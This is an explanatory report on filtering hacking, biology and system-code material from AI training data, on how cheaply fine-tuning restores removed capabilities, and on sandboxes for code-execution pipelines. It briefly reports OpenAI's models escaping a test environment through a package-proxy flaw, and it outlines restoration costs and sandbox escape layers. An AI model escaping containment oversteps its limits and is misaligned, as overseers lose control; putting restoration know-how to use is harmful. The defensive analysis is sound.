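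How much data an attacker needs to restore a filtered capability depends heavily on what counts as restored. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because predicting text in a familiar style is easier to relearn than the facts needed to answer hard questions, and the models and filters also differed.

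Glarou and Jaggi made the loss of medical ability last longer by also training the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They did this for one step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 20 novels' worth of text.

Researchers have not settled whether restoring a filtered ability will become harder as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more computing power and a larger share of their original training data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, that share fell as models grew. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed after filtering alone changed little, from 130,000 for their smallest model to 100,000 for their largest. Differences in training partly explain these results, since Maiwald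 and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, while the other two teams trained larger models on more.

Other work on biological models reaches similar conclusions. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly recovers knowledge excluded from training in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not to stop them.

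Filtering is more effective when a company keeps its model's weights private, because outsiders cannot freely retrain the model, although they can still put documents into the prompt.

### Can a filtered model tell good requests from bad?

Lee and colleagues argue that filtering works badly in combination with training a model to refuse harmful requests, because the model has to know what a dangerous answer looks like to recognise the question. They kept hazardous biology in the training data and marked the sentences with a special token that outside users cannot apply. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse when it was absent.

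With this method, a 14-billion-weight model's score on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. It refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model that had learned only to refuse. Across 24 training runs, models that knew more of the hazardous material tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate correlation (0.54). The method protects a model only if its weights are private, because anyone with the weights could use the hidden knowledge.

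Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blanked-out medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

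The two results are compatible if refusing a whole subject is easier than making distinctions within it. A filtered model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. A model that had never seen file operations might likewise learn to refuse every request that involves files. But it would probably be poor at the more important task of telling a request for a backup tool from a request for ransomware.

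### Which results carry over to code

A model trained without material on a subject will be worse at it, and this probably holds for code too. The subjects in the experiments by Roland and colleagues included Lisp and cybersecurity papers. Fine-tuning should also restore the lost ability as easily as it does in biology, since nothing about the method is specific to that subject.

The success of *Deep Ignorance* may be harder to repeat for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Some attack knowledge is precise, such as the details of a flaw in a particular program. But finding new flaws draws on reading code, understanding memory and reasoning about what a program will do, all of which ordinary programming also teaches. A topic filter could remove write-ups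 of known attacks and leave much of this skill in place. There is little evidence on how much would remain, apart from a few released models whose developers left out hacking material.

File and network operations require precise knowledge in one sense, because a model has to know that the function is called `os.remove` and takes a path. But this knowledge appears in millions of documents, including the manuals and tutorials that an operation filter leaves in place. It is also short enough to include in a prompt, where the documentation for `os.remove` fits into a paragraph.

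O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if an attacker has to find the dangerous document first, since the attacker could simply read it. This is less reassuring for code, because someone who pastes a page of documentation into the model still gets a program that the model has written and, with the right tools, run and corrected.

An attacker would also have no trouble finding training data. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the expense of assembling dangerous biology papers would hold attackers back, but system code is free to download. The 810 million tokens of raw text that Yu and colleagues used for their Bash model allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token:

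- **For 7 billion weights:** 6 × 7 billion × 810 million ≈ 34 exaFLOPs, or about 110 dollars at the highest price in the protein study
- **For 32 billion weights:** 6 × 32 billion × 810 million ≈ 156 exaFLOPs, or about 510 dollars

No one has shown that this amount of text would be enough for a model that had never seen system code, and a model trained on thoroughly filtered data might need several times as much. Even at ten times the price, a criminal group that earns money from ransomware could easily afford the retraining. A system administrator who wants a script to delete old logs is much less likely to retrain a model, so an operation filter would probably hinder ordinary users more than attackers.

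## What happened when companies left hacking material out of leading models?

In 2026, Moonshot AI in Beijing and Anthropic in the United States each left hacking material out of part of a leading model's training. Both models could still attack software. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks in the company's own test of writing attacks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found software flaws almost as well as the company's most capable model at the time, but was much worse at turning them into working attacks.

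Moonshot left out a topic, while Anthropic left out a kind of task. Neither company describes removing ordinary file, network or system code, so their results provide little evidence about filters that remove such code.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner would not allow. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in the name without checking its length. Someone could find the vulnerability by noticing the missing check, reproduce it by sending a 200-byte name and seeing the program crash, and patch it by adding the check.

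Exploiting the flaw is usually much harder. The attacker has to work out what lies in memory after the 64 bytes, and choose the extra bytes so that the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Modern systems deliberately make this difficult by moving code and data to different addresses on each run and blocking the execution of instructions from memory meant for data. The attacker may need a second flaw that reveals the addresses, and then a long series of attempts that each build on the last.

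The ExploitBench test measures how far along this path a model gets. According to Anthropic, it divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each one. The tasks use 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

Defenders mostly need to find, reproduce and patch flaws, so a model that lost only the ability to exploit them would keep most of its benefit for defenders. But the skills overlap, because the crash that proves a flaw is real is also the starting point for an exploit. Even a model that only finds flaws is useful to an attacker who can write the exploit.

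### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's July model. Moonshot trained K3 much further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

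Moonshot made these cuts because it planned to publish the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro could meet that aim and still be very good at hacking, provided other models were at least as good. Moonshot wanted to keep some of the skill, arguing that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

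Moonshot also made these cuts only after K3 had finished pretraining, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security by then. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered biology out of their models' training data from the start. Moonshot's result may therefore understate what an earlier filter could achieve.

### How much ability the cuts removed

Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, uses real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. According to Antipov (2026) in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the model receives a program's source code, its compiled version and a short hint. It has to write an exploit, use it to run code of its choice in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or how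 much text it generates.

Moonshot tested two versions of K3.1 Pro, one with the cuts and one without. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for K3 and for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column shows the scores as numbers of tasks, assuming the test has 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
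| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model solved about nine tenths as many tasks as the version without the cuts. The further training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points without the cuts, which reduced that gain by only a sixth.

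The remaining gain of almost 48 points supports Moonshot's view that general skill at programming, debugging and long tasks also makes a model better at exploits. But the gain could have other causes, such as security material that the filter missed or extra training that taught the model to use what K3 already knew.

The assumption of 21 tasks comes from the scores. If each task counts as solved or unsolved, all four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, and the only other totals below 200 that fit are multiples of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by two tasks, and "twice as many failures" means four instead of two.

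A difference that small could easily be luck. If two equally able versions got different results on only two tasks, the version without the cuts would do better on both one time in four. If the test had 42 tasks and the results differed on four, that version would do better on all four one time in 16. The cuts probably did reduce the model's ability, since experiments in other subjects found an effect in the same direction, but Moonshot's test isn't precise enough to show by how much.

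Allowing three attempts also makes the gap look smaller. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model with a chance *p* of success per attempt would solve 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of the tasks within three attempts. The version without the cuts would need a *p* of about 54% to score 90.5%, and the released version about 43% to score 81.0%, so the gap would be about 12 points on a single attempt, compared with 9.5 over three.

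By the same arithmetic, an attacker could make up for the cuts by trying more times. With five attempts instead of three, the released version would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the other version solved with three. Extra attempts would help less than this in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty, but many attackers can keep trying.

As Antipov points out, Moonshot prepared the tasks and gave K3.1 Pro the vulnerable code and a hint. An attacker who starts with neither has more work to do, so these results do not mean that the model can break into eight programs out of ten.

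Moonshot seems to have narrowly met its stated aim. K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek's open model on this test, and would have scored above it without the cuts. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. By this reasoning, the release gives attackers little, because they could already download a model as good. But the next company can use K3.1 Pro to make the same argument, so open models as a group can become steadily better at attacks even if each release stays just behind the leading models.

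### Did ordinary programming suffer?

Moonshot AI says that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability. It reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the terminal test described earlier, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%.

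These comparisons don't measure how the cuts affected coding skill, because K3 had far less training and the rival models differ in many ways. The useful comparison would be with the version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts, but Moonshot doesn't appear to have published that version's coding scores. If the cuts had lowered ordinary programming scores by two or three points, the much larger gains from extra training could have hidden the drop.

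Low scores are just as hard to interpret. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. No evidence links this weakness to the missing security data.

### Tests by outsiders

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, builds its Cyber Index from three tests of defensive work, none of which requires a working exploit. In the first, which has 120 tasks, the model looks for a vulnerability in a real project and patches it without breaking anything else. The second measures whether the model finds flaws that experts have already confirmed. In the third, which has 131 tasks, each from a different C or C++ project, the model has to find, reproduce and patch mistakes in how a program handles memory.

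K3.1 Pro did very well on these tests before Moonshot released the weights. Franzen reports that it scored 64% on the index overall, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the memory tasks it scored 95%, up from 58% for K3.

K3.1 Pro did better than DeepSeek's model at finding and fixing flaws, but worse on Moonshot's exploit test. We would expect this if the cuts harmed its ability to write exploits more than its ability to find flaws. But the evidence is weak. The tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek's lead on Moonshot's test may be as small as one task. Artificial Analysis also had no version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to compare.

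An outside exploit test would be more informative. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Running K3.1 Pro on the same test would show how much the released model had improved on a measure Moonshot did not design, though it still wouldn't isolate the effect of the cuts.

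Outsiders can now run such tests, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the weights under the company's own licence. They can also test how quickly further training restores what the cuts removed, which matters more for an open model. Nobody appears to have published results from either test.

The formula used earlier for smaller models gives a rough estimate of the computing cost. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion for each token. Training it on 810 million tokens, the amount Yu and colleagues used for Bash, would take about 6 × 104 billion × 810 million operations, or 505 exaFLOPs. This would cost about 1,700 dollars at the price used before.

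The true cost would be much higher because all 2.8 trillion weights have to be in memory. That takes about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and training needs more. An attacker would have to rent many GPUs at once and know how to make them work together, which keeps out amateurs for now, regardless of what Moonshot removed. A well-funded group could manage it, and would only have to restore a fairly small loss rather than teach the model to write exploits from scratch.

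### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic had already tried to hold back hacking skills with Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026 it released Claude Opus 5, which it says it avoided training directly on offensive cyber tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The comparison uses a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for flaws in open-source programs by feeding them automatically generated inputs. The model has to find vulnerabilities and then exploit them, with little human guidance.

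Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but scored considerably lower on developing exploits. Anthropic presents this gap as an intended result of how it trained Opus 5. But the two are different models, and Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the public model built on the same base as Mythos 5. A less capable model could match a stronger one at finding vulnerabilities and still do worse at developing exploits, which is harder, even if both had trained on the same kinds of task.

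Moonshot's results make this explanation more plausible. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3, even though Moonshot had removed security data from its further training. Evidently, a model can become much better at writing exploits through greater general ability, without extra hacking practice. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus 5 with the offensive tasks included, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

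Moonshot's comparison is therefore better designed, though its test may be too small to give a precise answer. Anthropic's comparison shows more clearly that a leading model's ability to find vulnerabilities can differ from its ability to exploit them, but it doesn't show that leaving out a kind of task caused the difference.

Besides training, Anthropic uses classifiers to check requests to Opus 5, according to SecurityWeek. They allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities, but block exploit writing, scanning of compiled programs and penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences). In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Customers who join a verification programme can get a version with looser limits. Moonshot can put similar checks on its own service, but anyone who runs the published weights can leave them out.

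### Ordinary system code stayed in

K3.1 Pro's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggest how different Moonshot's topic filter was from an operation filter. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, up from 13% for K3. Moonshot removed hacking material, yet its model became far better at work made up largely of file and system operations. An operation filter applied to the same reinforcement learning environments would have removed most of the practice behind that improvement.

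File handling is again the easy part of the attack in Moonshot's exploit test. The model may need only a line or two of file-handling code, to retrieve the hidden string at the end.

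## How does a sandbox let a pipeline keep risky code?

A sandbox gives each program a disposable copy of the things it might damage and cuts off access to the rest. The log deletion function can then delete files that nobody needs, and the pipeline can record the result. The weather function is harder to accommodate. A sandbox can stop it from doing harm but can't supply the forecast, which comes from a computer that the pipeline doesn't control.

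### Two functions, layer by layer

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a sandbox they built at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou to run solutions to programming-contest problems. They used it to produce a training set of 27,965 problems, with an average of 86 tests each. *CodeAlchemy*, whose tracing pipeline came up earlier, uses a sandbox for programs in 14 languages. Both sandboxes rely on namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network or the other processes on a machine.

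In Fu and colleagues' sandbox, a program can write only to its own working directory, and the rest of the file system is read-only. To run the log deletion function there, a pipeline would put some old and new log files in that directory and pass its path to the function. `os.remove` would work normally. If the function received the path of the machine's real log folder by mistake, the kernel would block the deletion and Python would raise an error. The more permissive *CodeAlchemy* sandbox lets programs write to many system directories but keeps the changes in memory, so nothing reaches the disk.

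Both sandboxes also remove the network, so the weather function's request fails. *CodeAlchemy* first opens the network briefly, because many programs need libraries that the sandbox doesn't have. During this setup, a proxy (a program that forwards requests) allows connections only to well-known package registries, such as PyPI for Python. The sandbox then ends every process left from the setup and removes the network before the program itself starts.

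Fu and colleagues add an allowlist of system calls. Their sandbox intercepts each call with `ptrace`, a Linux facility that debuggers also use, and immediately ends the program if the call isn't on the list. The list for C and C++ has 78 system calls and the one for Python has 312, because the Python interpreter needs many calls of its own. Linux has fewer than 400 on an ordinary PC, so the Python list must permit most of them, and much of the protection must come from the other layers.

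An allowlist like this filters operations while the program runs. It avoids some mistakes of the text filters described earlier, because it catches `pandas.read_csv` opening a file and ignores a harmless `meter.read()`. But the list can't forbid opening files altogether, since Python has to open its own libraries. It also has to allow `unlink`, or the sandbox will stop the log deletion function when it tries to delete the first old log.

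Contest solutions only read input and print an answer, so Fu and colleagues lose little by being strict. A pipeline meant to keep system code needs a looser list and has to depend more on the private file system.

Resource limits guard against programs that run forever, fill the disk or endlessly start copies of themselves. Fu and colleagues limit processor time and memory, and cap file size at 64 MB. *CodeAlchemy* allows 30 seconds of processor time, 30 GB of memory, 30 processes and 1,000 open files. Neither example function would normally come close to these limits. But a limit on processor time doesn't stop a program that is waiting, because waiting uses almost no processor time. A sandbox that let the weather function contact a server would also need a limit on elapsed time, in case the server never replied.

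After the run, the pipeline deletes the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) describes a service for AI agents that creates a new container from a saved snapshot for each script, runs the script and destroys the container. With a new copy each time, every run of the log deletion function starts with the same set of old logs, as long as the pipeline sets their ages relative to the time of the run.

### What the program shares with the host

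How much protection these layers give depends on what the program shares with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. Containers use namespaces to restrict what a program can see and control groups to limit its memory and processor time, but they share the host's kernel. When the log deletion function runs in a container, its `unlink` call goes to the same kernel that manages the host's files. The kernel normally keeps the two sets of files apart, but a malicious program that exploits a flaw in the kernel could escape the container.

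OpenAI wanted more protection for Codex in 2021 than a container alone provides. Chen and colleagues chose gVisor, an open-source tool from Google that separates the container from the host by imitating the host's resources. It intercepts many system calls before they reach the host's kernel, so an attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a way from there into the host.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware separates from the host. Here the `unlink` call goes to the microVM's kernel and changes only the microVM's disk. The OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for this design in a July 2026 talk, according to the technology news site The Stack (not the code corpus). A program that took over the microVM's kernel would still have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine or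 imitates its disk and network card. Bhardwaj said this made escape much harder but not impossible. That same month, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment by another route, through a flaw in a proxy for downloading packages.

| Where the program runs | What handles its system calls | What an attacker has to break to control the host |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the host | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or its permissions |
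| Container | The host's kernel, with a restricted view | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor, for many of the calls | gVisor, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | The virtual machine software |

### Running code at scale

*CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes using sandboxes to make training data for Meta's Code World Model. Meta built more than 35,000 "executable repository images". Each is a saved container that holds a software project, the libraries it needs and a working setup for its tests.

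Meta built the images in two ways. In one, a language model read a project's documentation, installed what the project needed and tried to get a good number of its tests to pass. In the other, Meta took the instructions that many projects give GitHub for testing each new version automatically, ran them on its own machines and saved the container once the tests were running. Developers have to keep these instructions correct because GitHub reports a failure as soon as they stop working, whereas documentation often goes out of date.

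Meta used the images to collect two kinds of data. It recorded traces from the tests of more than 21,000 images, in addition to traces of 120 million separate Python functions. It also collected 3 million sessions in which a language model tried to repair a project by editing files and running shell commands. Slightly more than half of the sessions dealt with real bug reports, and the rest with bugs that Meta had inserted, for example by swapping two variables. Meta kept the failed sessions too, because it wanted the Code World Model to learn how a computer responds to commands.

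Running code in a sandbox doesn't automatically put its side effects into the training data. Meta's function traces record local variables but leave out external side effects. A trace of the log deletion function would show `name` and `path` changing and the line with `os.remove` running, but not the file disappearing. A repair session would show that if the model listed the folder before and after.

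Meta compared the effects of these data on models with 8 billion weights. Adding traces greatly improved predictions on CRUXEval but did not help with SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects. Adding the repair sessions as well raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 18.4% to 22.1%, or about 18 more of its 500 problems, while CRUXEval output prediction rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. This suggests that models learn something from practice in changing files that they don't learn from traces of variables. But the sessions also resemble the repair test much more closely than the traces do, which may account for much of the gain.

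*CodeAlchemy* started with 4 million files and ended with 1.3 million pairs of code and trace, using 5,430 libraries. A builder who wanted to keep the same programs with an import allowlist would have had to approve all 5,430. The pipeline ran 288 sandboxes at once on 12 machines. If each of the 4 million files had used 30 seconds of processor time on each of its three runs, the work would have taken about two weeks:

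4,000,000 × 3 × 30 ÷ 288 = 1,250,000 seconds, or 14.5 days

Most programs probably finished much sooner, although this figure leaves out the time for installing libraries.

The totals imply that about two thirds of the files produced no usable pair, not the roughly 75% mentioned earlier. Some of these files may have had empty traces because of a crash or a failed installation, so that fraction doesn't show how many programs were unstable.

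*CodeAlchemy* would probably not have kept the log deletion function as it stands, even though its sandbox could have contained it safely. Before running a file, the pipeline had a language model rewrite it to report its progress and behave the same way every time. The instructions ruled out timestamps, and the tests could not depend on files that someone had prepared by hand. The model would therefore probably have turned the function into the list version described earlier, which has no file operations.

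### Imitating files and imitating the network

A sandbox can imitate file operations very accurately. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) demonstrates this with a tool that runs a shell script each time the user saves it and shows what each command would do to the user's files, without changing them.

The tool places an overlay on top of the real file system. When a script reads a file that it hasn't changed, it gets the real file. When it writes to a file, the tool saves the new version in a separate folder, and later reads return that version. If the log deletion function ran this way, the old logs would disappear from the overlay, but the real files would stay on the disk.

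Horowitz and Heer stack two overlays to find out which command made which change. After each command, the tool records any changes in the upper overlay, moves them to the lower one and clears the upper one for the next command. A pipeline could use the same method to add file changes to its traces.

This works because the result of a file operation depends on the contents of the file system and the rules of the kernel, and the sandbox has both. But the overlay has to catch every operation. The macOS prototype doesn't catch operations on absolute paths, so a script that deleted `/Users/ana/old.log` would delete the real file.

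A reply from a remote computer depends on programs and data that the sandbox doesn't have. The weather function's code, for example, contains no information about whether it is raining in Oslo. Horowitz and Heer conclude that simulating requests to arbitrary computers is impossible, because nobody can predict in general how those computers would respond.

Allowing the real request isn't always safe either, because it could delete someone's account, incur a charge or use up a limited number of free requests. Horowitz and Heer suggest stopping the script at such a request and letting its author approve it or type in the expected reply, but they have not tested this. People couldn't do this for millions of training programs, so a pipeline needs an automatic substitute.

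The simplest is a mock, which Horowitz and Heer also propose automating and which Xie and colleagues used in *REPOST*. In Python, a test can replace `urlopen` with a stand-in that returns a prepared text:

```python
from io import BytesIO
from unittest.mock import patch

reply = BytesIO(b"Rain, 12 degrees")
with patch("__main__.urlopen", return_value=reply):
    print(weather_report("https://weather.example/today"))
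```

If this code is in the same file as the weather function, it prints "Rain, 12 degrees" without using a network. The function's code stays the same, so a model can still learn from it how to open an address and decode the reply. But the stand-in accepts any address, even a misspelt one, so the test doesn't check whether the function would contact the right service.

A recorded reply is more realistic. The pipeline runs the function once with network access, saves the request and the reply, and returns the saved reply whenever the function repeats that request. This suits a fixed program but is less useful in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new code. If the new code requested tomorrow's forecast instead of today's, there might be no matching recording.

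A mock service is a small server inside the sandbox that can respond to requests nobody has recorded. It follows rules, such as returning a made-up forecast for any city on a list. It can also simulate failures by reporting that it is overloaded or by not replying. A model could use it to practise the retries and time limits that the weather function lacks, which it could rarely do with a reliable real service. However, someone has to write the server, and a model may learn any mistakes in how it behaves.

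For tasks that only read web pages, a pipeline can serve saved copies. A question about a saved page keeps the same answer even if the original changes or disappears. But saved pages can't process an order or check a password, so they are of little use for programs that send data.

Software packages are easier because a pipeline can download them in advance. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding-agent training system that puts everything the tests need into each task's image, so the tests give the same result whether or not a package registry is online.

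### What sandboxes cost

The sandbox itself can be quick. Fu and colleagues compared theirs with Firejail, a widely used sandbox, on solutions to 8,234 contest problems. Theirs took 902 seconds, about a tenth of a second per problem, and Firejail took 1,006. In a larger trial with 100 tests per problem, theirs took 15,514 seconds, 45% less than Firejail's 28,014. They have not yet tried their sandbox in reinforcement learning.

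A sandbox can also reject programs that work. In the trial with 8,234 problems, 7,058 solutions passed in Fu and colleagues' sandbox and 6,851 in Firejail. The solutions and tests were the same, so the sandboxes must have caused the difference of 207. Builders who replace an operation filter with a sandbox will still lose some good code, though probably much less than with the filter.

Recording what a program does can take more time than containing it. A photo-sorting script took 3.5 seconds in *ShellVis* and 0.5 seconds on its own, and Horowitz and Heer attribute most of the difference to the messages that report each step.

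Preparing the environment is often slower than running the code. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a way to train software engineering agents without containers. The method needs about 5% of the storage of a container-based setup and prepares each environment in about 24 seconds on average, roughly a quarter of the usual time. It achieves this partly by skipping steps such as creating a container's namespaces. Those steps help isolate a container, so a sandbox that skips them has to isolate its programs in some other way.

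In reinforcement learning, the model's work usually takes longer than setting up the sandbox. *LEGO-RL* reports that setting up sandboxes and checking results take a fairly small share of the time on average, but that a few cases are very slow. If the trainer waits for a whole batch, one sandbox that takes five minutes to start can delay a hundred others. Meta avoided this by having some machines collect new sessions while others updated the model.

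Another remedy is to start sandboxes in advance. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that has created millions of sandboxes for training agents. Starting the grading sandboxes early shortened the wait for them but reserved more processor time, and the tests did not show that training became faster overall. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the overhead of these environments separately from that of the model, which suggests that developers now consider it significant in its own right.

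Large companies can spread the engineering work over many projects. Meta's internal service runs tens of thousands of code snippets per second in isolated containers. Even at 10,000 per second, it could run the 2.3 million functions from *Case2Code* in about four minutes, while Shao and colleagues needed about an hour. A small team without such a service would have to build or rent one.

Builds also fail, especially for old code. Meta wanted traces from earlier versions of its projects, but it had set up each image for one version, and earlier versions often need older libraries. It tried up to 40 earlier versions of each project and kept at most four that worked, so that no project would dominate the data.

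A failed build can also mislead a model during reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes a correct function for deleting logs, but the sandbox never creates the test folder. The test fails, and training discourages the correct answer. *LEGO-RL* therefore pins library versions and stops as soon as the setup goes wrong, so that the system can distinguish a broken environment from a mistake by the model.

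## When should a pipeline filter, sandbox or do both?

The choice depends on whether the pipeline runs the code and on whom the builder wants to protect. A pipeline that runs code written by strangers or by a model needs a sandbox, and a lightweight filter in front of it can help. A sandbox doesn't limit what people do with the finished model, because they can run it outside one. To influence that use through the training data, a builder has to change what the model learns, and the evidence so far favours removing dangerous topics over ordinary operations.

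| Method | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails | What the model still learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static check before a run | The machine that runs the code | Very little computing, but some harmless exercises | It misses operations inside libraries or absent from its list | System code in the raw text, but with less practice |
| Operation filter on the whole corpus | No machine, if nobody runs the text | Most system code, and probably some skill at system work | Manuals and tutorials still explain the operations | Whatever the remaining text teaches |
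| Topic filter | People whom a user might attack with the model | Some useful security knowledge | General skill fills the gap, or further training does | Ordinary system code |
| Sandbox | The machine and its network during the run | Engineering work, storage and set-up time | Flaws or wrong settings let a program out | Everything the sandbox allows, harmful or not |
| Static check and sandbox | The machine, with two barriers | The costs of both | A program gets past both | System code in the raw text, and practice with whatever passes the check |

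### The same program in two places

A pipeline can reject a program as an exercise and still train a model on its text. Suppose a builder pretrains a model on a large set of public Python files, then turns single functions from those files into exercises with inputs and outputs. The builder bans file operations from the exercises, so the pipeline never runs a function that deletes logs. But the model has already learned to predict that function's text, including `os.remove(path)`.

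Banning file, network and system operations from fine-tuning data is enough if the builder only wants to protect the machine that runs the code. It comes too late to keep the model from learning how to delete files, because the model already learned that in pretraining. Teams that fine-tune a model often can't filter the pretraining data, because someone else did the pretraining.

Extending the ban to the raw text as a precaution is the opposite mistake, because it removes training examples of system code that nobody was going to run.

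### Scanning code before running it

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained a model to answer questions about pictures by writing code that crops, rotates or sharpens them. This code has to open an image and save the edited copy, so a ban on all file operations would have stopped the system from working. Their sandbox scans the code for a list of dangerous operations, such as remove, unlink, move and rename, and if it finds one, it skips the run and returns an error. It also stops any program that runs for more than 10 seconds.

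A list like this can't catch every way of losing a file. Code that saves an edited picture under the original's name destroys the original without using any of the four operations. A scan that matches plain words will also stop harmless code such as `boxes.remove(box)`, which takes an item off a Python list. The scan and the time limit suit the accidents that a small model is likely to cause while editing images, but they would be a weak defence against hostile code.

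The scan probably also changed what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues used the same sandbox to check their training examples and discarded code that didn't run. An example that called `os.remove` would have returned an error and presumably been discarded.

After its syntax tree check, the biology tool *SeqMaestro* runs each function with a minimal set of built-in functions and a restricted version of Python's import mechanism. This limits what code can do if it gets past the first check. These checks stop casual misuse but not a determined adversary, which would require process isolation that *SeqMaestro* doesn't attempt.

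There is some evidence that deliberate attacks get through static checks. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which a language model writes control programs for a trapped-ion machine, which holds charged atoms in place. In adversarial tests, some unsafe code passed because it used constructs that the blocklist didn't name. The paper therefore recommends an allowlist, while accepting that an allowlist may reject legitimate programs.

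How much a static check adds to a sandbox depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose the check misses 5% of dangerous programs and the sandbox fails to contain one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one dangerous program in 20,000 does damage (0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005). That estimate may be roughly right for accidents, but someone who can write a program that escapes a sandbox can probably also hide it from a text search. If every program that can escape also passes the check, the rate is one in 1,000, the same as with the sandbox alone.

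The better the sandbox, the less reason there is to filter programs with a static check. When each program has its own disposable files, rejecting code that calls `os.remove` protects nothing and discards useful examples. The pipeline could still run the check and record the result as a label, which would show how much file and network code the data contains.

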